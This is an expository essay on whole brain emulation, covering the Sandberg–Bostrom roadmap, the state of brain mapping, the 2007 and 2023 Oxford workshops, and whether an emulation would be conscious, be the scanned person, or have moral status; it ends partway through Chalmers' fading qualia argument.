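# Whether a digital emulation of a human brain would preserve mind, identity and moral status

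## What a whole brain emulation is, and the three questions it raises

A whole brain emulation, informally called an "upload", is a software model of a particular brain, built from a detailed scan and accurate enough to behave essentially as the original would. Nobody has made one of a human brain. Later technical work still takes its definitions from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. The roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what building an emulation would require. They left aside whether it would have a mind, whose mind that would be and what obligations people would have towards it.

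### From a brain to a running program

A whole brain emulation starts with a scan. Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into pieces thin enough to image, and record each piece at a resolution that shows the junctions between nerve cells. With present methods, this can only happen after death. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the mapping as inherently destructive, with slices often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).

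Next, software has to turn the images into a model. It corrects distortions, follows each neuron's branches from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions across which one neuron signals to another) and sorts the cells into types. It must also estimate quantities that the images do not show directly, such as how strongly each synapse acts on its target. The resulting model is a database of parts, with equations for how each part changes over time.

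In the last stage, a computer applies those equations over and over. A brain normally receives signals from a body and sends commands back to it, so the emulation also needs a simulated body, and possibly simulated surroundings for that body to sense and move around in.

The builders would need little theory of how the brain works as a whole. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythmic, coordinated firing, which some neuroscientists think helps the brain bind separate features into one perceived object. If that firing arises from the properties of individual cells, a correct model of the cells will produce it, even if no one knew to look for it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers could therefore know every component and every interaction and still not understand how these give rise to consciousness or intelligence. A successful project might produce a talking emulation without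 giving its builders a theory for judging whether it was conscious.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means getting one machine to run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level workings. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them. A footnote gives the distinction in symbols. Let S be the original system, here a brain. At time t it has an internal state x(t). One rule, f, takes that state and the current input I and yields the next state, and another rule, g, yields the output O:

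x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model, T, has states X(t) and rules F and G of its own:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

T simulates S if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. T emulates S if, in addition, F = f up to a bijective transformation of X(t), meaning a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The relabelling allows a voltage across a cell membrane to become a number in a computer's memory, provided the numbers succeed one another as the voltages did. The condition also rules out a model with the wrong insides that gets its outputs right through a clever choice of G. (The footnote adds a bound on how far the states x and X may differ. That sits awkwardly with the idea of a mere simulation, whose states need not resemble the original's at all, and the verbal definition is the safer guide.)

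Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for any brain model to meet. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with slightly different starting states soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, which is that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Brains function despite this noise, so a model that met the standard might not do exactly what the original person does, but it would do something that person could have done.

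Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a program may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. Recordings of neural activity have a similar limitation. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that many different settings of a neural model's hidden parameters can account for the same recorded activity, and that more recordings alone do not remove the ambiguity. A good match to the data is therefore weak evidence that a model's internal workings are correct.

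Whether something is an emulation also depends on the level of description. A model may copy the causal pattern of firing neurons exactly but ignore the chemistry inside them. It then emulates the brain at the level of neural firing but only simulates it at the finer level of chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a one-to-one model containing all the *relevant* properties of the original, and they call the choice of those properties a crucial issue. Experience might depend on properties that are not relevant to behaviour.

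### The ladder of success

The roadmap grades achievement on a scale that runs from an inventory of brain parts to the survival of a person.

| Level | Name | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's objects at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of an entire brain |
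| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that the brain's low-level objects map one-to-one onto objects in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | The running model shows a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, though not that of anyone in particular |
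| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to that of the scanned brain than to any other brain's, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The emulation can fill a human role such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell its responses from the original person's |
| 6b | Mind emulation | The emulation has subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have produced |
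| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The scanned person's mind carries on in the emulation, which either is that very person or counts as a successor in whom he or she survives |

Level 5 requires less than it may seem to. An emulation could pass while lacking many memories, since it only has to resemble its original more than it resembles anyone else. Above level 5 are 6a, 6b and 6c, which are parallel criteria rather than successive steps. Sandberg and Bostrom write that it is not obvious how these three relate to one another, or how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve them, and they confine their analysis to levels 1 to 5. They do note that a one-to-one copy of a brain in matter, rather than in software, appears to meet every criterion with the possible exception of 6c. So it remains open whether even a perfect physical duplicate, whose consciousness hardly anyone would doubt,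 is the same person as the original.

The scale has no rung for moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, so that one can be wronged.

### How much detail is enough

No foreseeable computer will track every particle in a brain, so whole brain emulation depends on most of the fine detail not mattering. This condition is called scale separation, and it means that a modeller can predict a system's large-scale behaviour without following events at much smaller scales. Ordinary computers have this property because their logical operations work correctly whatever individual electrons do, which is why one computer can emulate another bit by bit. Lasers also have it, but turbulent fluids do not, so predicting their large eddies requires modelling the small ones.

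Nobody knows whether the brain has a level of detail below which an emulation could safely simplify. Stimulating individual neurons can influence an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom consider several possible cut-offs. A simple rule for signal strength might replace the detailed chemistry of a synapse, or average concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model of whole cortical columns could replace models of the individual neurons. If there is no usable cut-off between the atom and the whole brain, whole brain emulation is infeasible, and only partial simulations are possible, each suited to particular phenomena.

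They adapted a scale of eleven levels from John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants, to describe how detailed a model is. The coarsest levels represent abstract information processing (1), connections between brain regions (2) and average activity in populations of neurons (3). Level 4 represents neurons that fire individual spikes. Level 5 adds their electrical details, such as ion channels, currents and voltages, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. The remaining levels add protein concentrations and gene expression (7), the states of protein complexes (8), their distribution within the cell (9), the random behaviour of single molecules (10) and quantum interactions (11). Deeper levels need more computing power. Shallower levels require more understanding of the brain, because the computations of a brain region, unlike basic mechanics, are not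 well understood.

In an informal poll, most workshop participants put the necessary depth at levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two others thought an early emulation might need elements from levels 8 and 9. The consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would require a scan with a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50 nanometres across or less. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, and that level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything the ion channels and internal signalling contribute. The poll is weak evidence because the thirteen participants Sandberg and Bostrom thank by name were all willing to spend two days on the subject, and their answers concerned what it takes to reproduce a brain's function. Seventeen years after the roadmap,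 a survey of the field by Zanichelli and colleagues still treats the necessary level of detail as an open empirical question.

### What the roadmap takes for granted

Scale separation is one of several assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom state explicitly. Another is that an ordinary digital computer could in principle compute what a brain does, or that any uncomputable aspect of brain activity makes no difference to behaviour. This draws on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute every function that a physical system can compute. The thesis doesn't cover speed, so they also assume that people can build a machine able to run the model. They further assume that neuroscientists can understand the brain's lowest-level components well enough to model them, and that nobody needs to understand more about the brain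 than its parts and how they interact. Finally, they assume that modelling the brain and some parts of the body is enough to produce accurate behaviour.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* holds that emulation up to and including level 6a needs no strong metaphysical commitment. Level 6b requires multiple realizability, the claim that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix everything about the mind, is convenient but not strictly necessary, because some rival theories would also let mental properties appear in an emulation.

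That last claim seems right, and it shows how closely the list is tied to behaviour. The computability assumption allows the brain to have uncomputable features that don't affect behaviour, although such features could still matter to experience. Multiple realizability is also weaker than what 6b needs. Someone could accept that octopuses and people both feel pain, despite their very different nervous systems, and still deny that a running program could feel it. The roadmap makes no assumption about personal identity.

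### How far the engineering has come

A human emulation is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete synapse-level wiring maps only for small animals, including a roundworm and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged in such detail is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, of which human checkers had fully corrected 104 by the first release. Imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Recent zebrafish projects cost around $100 per reconstructed neuron, which for 86 billion human neurons comes to $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) plots costs falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030 and sets $100 billion as the budget threshold for a human map. Even a complete map would not be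 enough. Kording and colleagues say that neuroscientists cannot yet convert images of brain tissue into models that reliably reproduce measured brain activity, and that the paired data needed to learn the conversion do not exist.

Computing is further along than biology. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its neurons are simple, its synapses never change, and a random-number generator fills in the individual connections to fit statistics from brain scans, so by the definition above it is a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a five-year plan to train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of imaging from about 100 people, using methods that do not resolve single neurons. The Allen Institute's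 *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "a few decades" away and full fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away. In Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, also expects a human emulation within a few decades. The two estimates are not independent, since the institute employs one of Schons's co-authors. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, which announces a 2026 review of "digital twins" (models kept up to date with measurements from a living brain), says the first step, mapping every synapse in a human brain, is at present far beyond technical and economic feasibility.

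### Three separate questions

Suppose that all of this succeeds, and an emulation wakes up, talks and remembers its childhood. Would it be conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be it? Would it be the person whose brain was scanned? And what would people owe it? Everyday talk of "uploading yourself" treats these as one question, but answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others.

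In one thought experiment, a harmless future scanner scans Ann's brain on Monday, and on Tuesday a computer starts the emulation, which we assume is fully conscious. It thinks of itself as Ann. But Ann is at home with a toothache that the emulation does not feel, and either of them could die without the other noticing. They are alike but not numerically identical, meaning they are not one and the same. Most people would conclude that the emulation is not Ann, so a yes to the question about consciousness does not imply a yes to the question about identity.

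If a technician put Ann's emulation through a simulated fire for fun, and it felt the burning, he would have wronged it, even though the real Ann was safe at home. Strangers have a claim not to be tortured, so an emulation could be owed decent treatment without being the person it was copied from.

The reverse case is harder. Suppose Ben's brain does not survive his scan, and his emulation has his memories, his temper and his plans for the garden, but no experience. Whether Ben has survived depends on what a person's survival consists in. One family of views says it consists in psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, character and intention. Someone who defines those states purely by their role in producing thought and behaviour could say that the chains are unbroken and that Ben, oddly, survives without experiencing anything. Someone who thinks that a person lasts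 only as long as a capacity for experience lasts will say that Ben is dead. For those who hold that each of us is a living human animal, Ben died when his brain did, even if the emulation were as conscious as he had been.

The roadmap's test for 6c tends to tie identity to experience, perhaps unintentionally. The test is whether the emulation is a proper object of "prudentially rational self-concern" for the original, meaning whether Ben, before the scan, would have reason to care about its future as he cares about his own. Much of that kind of concern is about future pain and pleasure, and an emulation without experience would have neither. But some of it is about other things, as Ben may also want somebody to finish the garden.

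Opinions on moral status divide along similar lines. Many philosophers base it on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On that view, an emulation without consciousness cannot be wronged, and neither can a conscious being that sees colours but is indifferent to everything, because it has nothing at stake. Others base moral status on rational agency, on having aims that can be pursued or frustrated, or on relationships with others. Some versions of these views would give Ben's emulation claims of its own even if it felt nothing. People may also have duties that concern the emulation but are not owed to it. If it holds Ben's secrets, his widow can reasonably object to a company selling access to it, much as she could object to the sale of his letters.

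Identity matters again when we ask which claims an emulation has. If Ben's emulation is Ben, it owns his house, owes his debts and may still be married. If it is a new person with Ben's memories, it may well have no right to the house but still have a right not to be hurt or switched off.

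## What the 2007 Oxford workshop left out, and its reasons

The workshop that led to the 2008 roadmap addressed none of these three questions. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford University's philosophy faculty, held it on 26 and 27 May 2007. The official notice, Oxford Martin School's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2007), gives the potentially very large implications of a successful emulation as the reason for the workshop, but the programme did not cover them.

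### Who came, and what they produced

Some of the participants had worked on brain emulation for years. Ralph Merkle had written a technical report in 1989 that Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first careful analysis of the subject. Bruce McCormick had developed a microscope that slices and images tissue in a single step. He died later in 2007, and the roadmap is dedicated to his memory. The economist Robin Hanson had published on the economics of copyable minds in 1994. The participants also included at least three philosophers, Toby Ord, Nick Shackel and Rebecca Roache, and Bostrom is a philosopher himself, so the organisers had people able to discuss philosophy and left it out for other reasons.

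Hanson described the meeting in a blog post, *Scientists as Parrots*, right after it ended. He found the scientists professional in their presentations and mostly optimistic about emulating large brain areas and eventually whole brains. But they were uneasy about a consensus statement on feasibility and rates of progress because they feared for their funding. They usually described their work to funding agencies in other terms and expected a poor reaction to the phrase "whole brain emulation".

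A commenter under the post, apparently Bostrom, explained that the organisers wanted a basis for better forecasts and were not trying to promote the field. The commenter added, "We deliberately did not discuss the desirability of this research or its wider implications", and left those issues for a future occasion. This shows that the roadmap's explanation for the omission was not invented afterwards. The scientists raised funding as an objection to the consensus statement, but neither Hanson nor the commenter suggests that worries about funding also kept philosophy off the agenda.

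The roadmap began as a white paper that the organisers circulated among the participants, who suggested additions before, during and after the meeting. The IEET, a think tank that Bostrom chaired, announced its publication on 29 October 2008 (IEET, 2008). Sandberg and Bostrom call it a first draft. They follow the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who proposed "falsifiable design", in which anyone designing a technology that does not yet exist lists its untested assumptions and experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. This method suits questions such as whether an electron microscope image reveals the strength of a synapse. It is much harder to apply to whether an emulation would be the person scanned, because it is unclear what experiment could decide that.

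### The reasons for leaving philosophy out

Sandberg and Bostrom write that the workshop avoided socioeconomic effects and "philosophical issues such as theory of mind, identity or ethics". They call these topics important but say that discussing them would benefit from a more comprehensive understanding of the brain, which the workshop was meant to further. They add that future workshops would "likely" deal with these topics.

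The roadmap was not confined to the workshop's two days, and it gives other reasons for what it leaves out. It describes levels 6a, 6b and 6c (social role, conscious mind and personal identity) as poorly understood and "hard to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something researchers can measure. A page later it sets all three aside because of "the complexities and conceptual issues of consciousness".

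That last reason fits level 6b well but the other two badly. An employer could find out whether an emulation can do a job, and acquaintances could judge whether it passes for the original. Personal identity does raise conceptual problems, but not all of them are about consciousness, as the case of the perfect physical duplicate showed.

Two other claims in the roadmap support the decision, although Sandberg and Bostrom do not present them as reasons for it. The first is that success up to level 6a requires no strong metaphysical assumption. If so, engineers could build an emulation that talks and does a job without settling what it is. The second is that building emulations would help answer philosophical questions. Sandberg and Bostrom write that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability, and they count the chance to test ideas about mind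 and identity among the reasons for interest in emulation.

Together these remarks suggest an argument for doing the engineering first. Sandberg and Bostrom never set it out, so the following is a reconstruction:

1. Researchers can work towards an emulation, and recognise success as far as level 6a, without any strong metaphysical assumption.
2. Nobody yet understands consciousness or personal identity well enough to turn levels 6b and 6c into usable tests.
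3. A better understanding of the brain would improve the discussion of mind, identity and ethics.
4. Research towards emulation will provide that understanding, and a working emulation would itself be evidence on some of the disputed points.
5. Nobody will have to make an important decision that depends on the answers before better answers are available.
6. Therefore the engineering should come first, and the philosophy can wait.

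The fifth step does not come from Sandberg and Bostrom, but the argument depends on it, because a discussion that would go better in thirty years may still be necessary now. They did not need so strong a claim to justify the workshop's scope, since a two-day meeting about microscopes and neural models does not have to cover ethics as well. The numbered argument makes a larger claim about the order in which a whole field should do its work.

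Parts of the roadmap are hard to reconcile with the fifth step. Sandberg and Bostrom consider how events might differ depending on which technology matures last. If it is computing power, increasingly complex animal emulations will probably appear first, and society will have time to adapt. If it is scanning resolution, the interpretation of scans or the modelling of neurons, powerful enough computers will already exist when the last obstacle is overcome. Small projects could then move quickly from simple animals to complex ones, and people might have little time to consider the prospect of a human emulation before one existed. Sandberg and Bostrom also argue that such a speculative technology is worth studying early because the stakes may be extremely high and weak methods are better than none. That argument would seem to apply to the philosophy too.

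### The philosophy that got in anyway

Sandberg and Bostrom could not keep philosophy out of the roadmap altogether. In *Misbehaving Machines*, the philosopher Shores (2011) describes them as defending philosophical assumptions that the technology needs in order to succeed. They list some of these assumptions more than they defend them. For example, they define multiple realizability but argue for it very little. They do argue philosophical points elsewhere, and at least one of their technical judgments relies on a claim about identity.

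The scanning methods Sandberg and Bostrom discuss would record the brain's structure but not its electrical and chemical activity at the time of the scan. Anything held only in that activity, such as the contents of working memory, would be lost, and the emulation would probably not remember the period just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that function and personal identity would still return. They point to patients who wake from comas and people who recovered after nearly drowning in cold water, even though their brain activity had temporarily ceased. They rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need the missing activity. Such a need, they say, would rule out most of the proposed scanning methods.

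The drowning cases are good evidence that a brain can restart from its structure. But in each case the same brain restarted in the same body, so these cases do not show that someone would survive as a program built from a record of that structure. A reader who doubts that copying preserves identity has no reason to be persuaded by them. Sandberg and Bostrom reason similarly about the spinal cord. The cord stores some learned control of movement, which a scan of the brain alone would miss, but they doubt that this would matter much for identity, because people with spinal injuries remain the same people. This analogy is better because the question is only whether a missing part makes a difference.

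On consciousness, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, the workshop's report, suggests that a simulation detailed enough to include every particle in the brain would plausibly achieve the higher levels of success, even if theories that tie the mind to quantum effects are correct. This depends on "some supervenience thesis". One set of properties supervenes on another if two things that match in the second set must also match in the first. So a physicalist who says that the mind supervenes on the physical holds that two physically identical brains must have the same experiences. But a computer simulating a brain is not physically identical to it, so the thesis would have to be that experience supervenes on some pattern of organisation that the brain and the computer share, which is much closer to the point in dispute.

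An appendix discusses gradual replacement, in which artificial parts take over from pieces of a living brain one at a time while the person continues to function. Sandberg and Bostrom say this might calm fears about losing consciousness or identity, but a footnote gives two reasons why it might not. The philosopher John Searle had argued that conscious experience would gradually disappear during the process. Another philosopher, Derek Parfit, had described a series of small changes that turns one person into someone clearly different, and gradual replacement might be such a series. Sandberg and Bostrom think gradual replacement is unlikely to be the first method used, but their reason is technical. The new parts would have to connect seamlessly with a living, changing brain at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre, and anyone who could do that could certainly use the same technology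 to take the brain apart and scan it. On some views of identity, the choice between these methods determines whether the patient survives, so a patient may want to consider more than convenience.

Sandberg and Bostrom also make scattered remarks about welfare. An emulated person might find a crude virtual environment confining or unstimulating, so long-term mental well-being might require a convincing one. A simulated body could perhaps do without the pain of inflammation, which "may be unnecessary verisimilitude". Using virtual laboratory animals might avoid the controversy over animal testing, unless people extended their concern for animal welfare to them. These remarks don't amount to a theory of what people would owe an emulation. But worrying that an emulation might feel confined makes little sense unless it can feel something, and Sandberg and Bostrom had set aside level 6b, which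 concerns whether it can.

### The discussions that followed

The expected discussions did take place, but the documented ones came later and mostly under other hosts. On 5 June 2010 Sandberg gave an invited talk, "Brain emulation ethics", at an online workshop on "substrate independent minds", minds that could run on something other than a biological brain. In his abstract, included in the published programme (ASIM community, 2010), he describes uncertainty in the philosophy of mind as one of the key issues for research ethics, because even early steps towards emulation may create systems whose mental status, and therefore moral status, is profoundly unclear. He expected this to be an obstacle to ethical approval. If he was right, researchers will face some of the philosophical questions while working on their first partial models, long before anyone has emulated a human brain.

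Kenneth Hayworth, who had been at Oxford in 2007, went further in his abstract for the same event. He thought the case for mind uploading rested on a foundation "as intellectually fragile as can be". It left open which process in the brain produces consciousness, how precisely a simulation must reproduce that process, and whether the result would be the original person or a copy. He asked how anyone could design a coherent research strategy without at least provisional answers. This directly challenges the first step of the argument above. The roadmap determines how much detail an emulation needs by what it takes to reproduce the brain's function, while Hayworth wanted to work this out from a scientific theory of the conscious self. Prisco (2010), in *Workshop on Advancing Substrate Independent Minds Held in Teleplace*, reports that he left the workshop convinced that uploading is possible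 in principle, but also that it may require people to revise their current notions of the self.

Sandberg continued to work on the ethics. The Future of Humanity Institute recorded a talk entitled "Making Minds Morally" in June 2013, and *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) is a full-length paper on the subject.

The workshops closest to what the roadmap forecast came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which Randal Koene, another 2007 participant, founded and chairs. Carboncopies' *Metaphysics and Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation* (2018) announces an online session on 15 September 2018. Michael Cerullo gave a two-part presentation, then joined Koene, Hayworth and Keith Wiley for a panel discussion.

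The following year the foundation began a series on updating the roadmap. The first event, on 1 June 2019, was a review of the 2008 text. Carboncopies' *Oxford Roadmap Review* (2019) says the organisers planned to bring back some of the original participants. The third event dealt with consciousness and how to define or measure it, both from outside and from the subject's point of view. The fourth, on 15 March 2020, was about personal identity. Its announcement, Carboncopies' *What is Personal Identity and how can it Survive Mind Uploading* (2020), calls consciousness a critical property of a successful emulation, and identity the property that raises the most debate when the aim is to upload a person. The announcement does not show whether the participants settled the question.

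In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned levels 6b and 6c "for completeness" but did not discuss them further. With these sessions, Carboncopies made consciousness and identity part of the project to revise the roadmap. Its account of the revision describes the goal of emulation as replicating the functions of a brain "including consciousness, memories, and personality", whereas the 2008 definition required only that the model behave in essentially the same way as the original.

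### The 2023 workshop

On 22 and 23 May 2023, sixteen years after the first workshop, thirty researchers met outside Oxford to reconsider emulation. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit founded in 1987 to support high-impact technologies, hosted the meeting. Sandberg, who still worked at the separate Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, chaired it with Foresight's president, Allison Duettmann.

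The reason for meeting had changed. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) explains that many people had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) sooner, and feared that it might not share human aims. On this view, an emulation would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", and having such minds sooner might make unaligned AI less dangerous. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, summarises an earlier Carboncopies workshop on the same theme, held in March 2019, at which Koene presented interviews with Sandberg and two other researchers.

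Ethics was on the agenda in 2023. One of the workshop's four objectives was to determine the strategic, ethical and risk issues, and the Foresight Institute's event page had a more pointed version, which was whether any such issues speak against a faster pace. But the workshop report's summary of Duettmann's opening talk lists "driving conversation beyond philosophical discussion" among the goals. The 2007 organisers had put the philosophy off until later, and now one of the organisers wanted to get past it. The two aims are compatible if the ethical issues are a short list of possible objections to check before going ahead, but they are harder to combine if the ethics depends on whether an emulation would be conscious, which is still a philosophical question.

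One of the 21 talks dealt chiefly with what people might owe to artificial minds. In it, Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, distinguished making AI go well for humans from making it go well for the AI systems themselves, a topic he considered neglected. He suggested that consciousness might not be the only thing that gives an AI system a claim to moral consideration. According to Foresight Institute's summary, he treated emulations as an easy case because their similarity to humans means that people can regard them as conscious and as having moral status. They may well be easier than other AI systems, which have no human original to compare them with. But that reasoning assumes that emulations resemble humans in the ways that matter for consciousness, and somebody who thinks that experience depends on living tissue will not accept it. Sandberg, in his talk, stressed the need to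 consider ethics and security early in development, which is hard to reconcile with leaving them until the engineering is done.

Working groups then presented eight projects, and the participants voted for the most promising. First place and $3,000 went to a survey of methods for imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins in three dimensions. Second place and $2,000 went to a plan to find the simplest possible set of neurons, upload it and verify that its memory had survived. Third place and $1,000 went to a plan to map how brain–computer interfaces (devices that connect a brain directly to a computer) could help make AI safer. None of the eight had consciousness, identity or moral status as its main subject, although the group that came second said it would take ethics into account. The vote is only modest evidence about priorities, because the sums were small and the organisers had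 invited mainly technical researchers and asked them for projects that would move the field forward.

The closing notes of the workshop report return to ethics, listing the treatment of virtual laboratory animals, invasive procedures on human subjects, failed uploads, breaches of privacy and the mistreatment of conscious emulations. They also call for standards for recognising sentience in non-human beings. The list does not include the question of whether an emulation would be the person scanned, and personal identity comes up mainly as a motive for emulation. In his talk on costs, Jacob Cannell named two main reasons to pursue emulation, the economic value of uploaded workers and the continuation of a person's identity, or immortality.

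The participants broadly agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed an update, and they planned to publish one at a workshop in 2024. Niccolò Zanichelli, who had spoken in 2023 about using machine learning in brain mapping, led the 2025 survey of the field with Schons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect three challenges to shape the next phase of research, all of them technical: agreeing on standard tests for an emulation, finding out which biological details it needs, and closing the gap between how well researchers can map a brain's structure and how well they can record its activity. The tests they call for would compare an emulation with its original in neural activity, in how it behaves in a body, and in how it responds when experimenters disturb it.

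## The argument that a faithful emulation would be conscious

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about multiple realizability, which Sandberg and Bostrom largely took for granted. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) defends a version of it for conscious experience by imagining the gradual replacement of a living brain's neurons. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) says this is perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of, but he thinks it fails.

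### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simple example. Pain is whatever state tends to result from bodily injury and to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In people, that state may be the firing of certain nerve fibres. A silicon Martian with an internal state that had the same causes and effects would be in pain too.

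A mental state's functional role includes its effects on other mental states as well as on behaviour. An actor can wince convincingly without being in pain because he lacks the right internal states. For the same reason, a functionalist need not accept that the language model trained on a writer's diary has the writer's beliefs.

Hilary Putnam's early version of functionalism compared the mind to a machine whose rules specify the next state and the output for each combination of current state and input. The 2008 roadmap defines emulation with rules of the same form. So on Putnam's early view, anything that emulates a brain in the roadmap's strict sense goes through the same mental states as the brain.

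Putnam also gave the classic argument for multiple realizability. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he claimed in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, although their brains are too different for them to share one kind of brain state. Mammals have a cortex, for example, and reptiles do not. If he was right, these animals are actual cases of multiple realization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes such actual cases from multiple realizability, which extends to imagined cases such as silicon androids.

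The case for emulation depends on both functionalism and multiple realizability. According to functionalism, any state that plays the right causal role is a mental state. That could be true even if only neurons were chemically able to play the role. Multiple realizability adds that other materials can play it. If a computer running a faithful emulation can, then its states have the same causes and effects as the original brain's, so it has the original's beliefs, memories and pains.

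### Thought and experience

Many people find this argument convincing about thought but not about feeling. Suppose Ben's emulation recalls where he planted the tulips, works out that someone should dig up the bulbs and asks his widow to do it. It is hard to say what else remembering and planning would require.

Subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, is harder to define by what it does. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) argues that if we knew a system's physical structure completely, we might be able to tell whether it was intelligent, but it seems we still would not know what, if anything, it experienced. He cites Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist in a black-and-white room who knows everything about the physical processes of colour vision but does not know what it is like to see red. Someone impressed by the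 story could accept that an emulation thinks and still doubt that it feels anything.

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience *qualia*, and two standard objections to functionalism concern them. In a case of inverted qualia, two people have states with the same causes and effects, but one experiences green where the other experiences red. In a case of absent qualia, a system has the same functional states as a conscious person but experiences nothing. Ned Block imagined the population of China passing messages by satellite to duplicate the organisation of his brain, and argued that the arrangement as a whole would feel nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also suggested that an experience might combine a functional state with a quale that is physical and chemical. If so, an emulation could reproduce the functional state without the quale.

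Chalmers replies that it is just as counterintuitive for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. He thinks the debate ends in a stand-off because both sides have only intuitions, and he hopes to break it with an argument about gradually replacing neurons.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the possible states of each part, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs, and how outputs depend on the states. The description doesn't mention what the parts are made of. Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they share this organisation in enough detail to determine how they are disposed to behave, and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the second condition, someone's sleeping twin might qualify. His *principle of organisational invariance* holds that every functional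 isomorph of a conscious system has experiences exactly like the original's.

His fading qualia argument begins by assuming the opposite and tries to show that this leads to something very hard to believe:

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, called Robot, has no experience at all.
2. Between the person and Robot there is a series of possible systems, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that does the same job.
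3. Every system in the series has the same functional organisation, so they all behave alike and say the same things about their experience.
4. Since the person is conscious and Robot is not, experience must either vanish suddenly at one step or fade over many.
5. Sudden disappearance is very implausible.
6. Fading is very implausible too.
7. So the supposition is probably false, and Robot is conscious.

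Each chip needs converters that turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, and turn its results back into signals the surrounding neurons can use. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, the chips can communicate digitally and the converters between them can be removed. At the end of the process, the system no longer relies on any biological parts.

Chalmers imagines the subject at a basketball game, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms, hearing shouting fans and having a throbbing headache. However much of the brain is silicon, the subject praises the uniforms and complains of the headache. The hypotheses differ only about what the subject experiences.

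| Hypothesis | 0% replaced | 50% replaced | 100% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience stays | Vivid colours, loud noise, throbbing headache | The same | The same |
| Experience vanishes suddenly | Vivid colours, loud noise, throbbing headache | Either the same or nothing, depending on where the threshold lies | Nothing |
| Experience fades | Vivid colours, loud noise, throbbing headache | Pale pink, a distant rumble, a slight twinge | Nothing |

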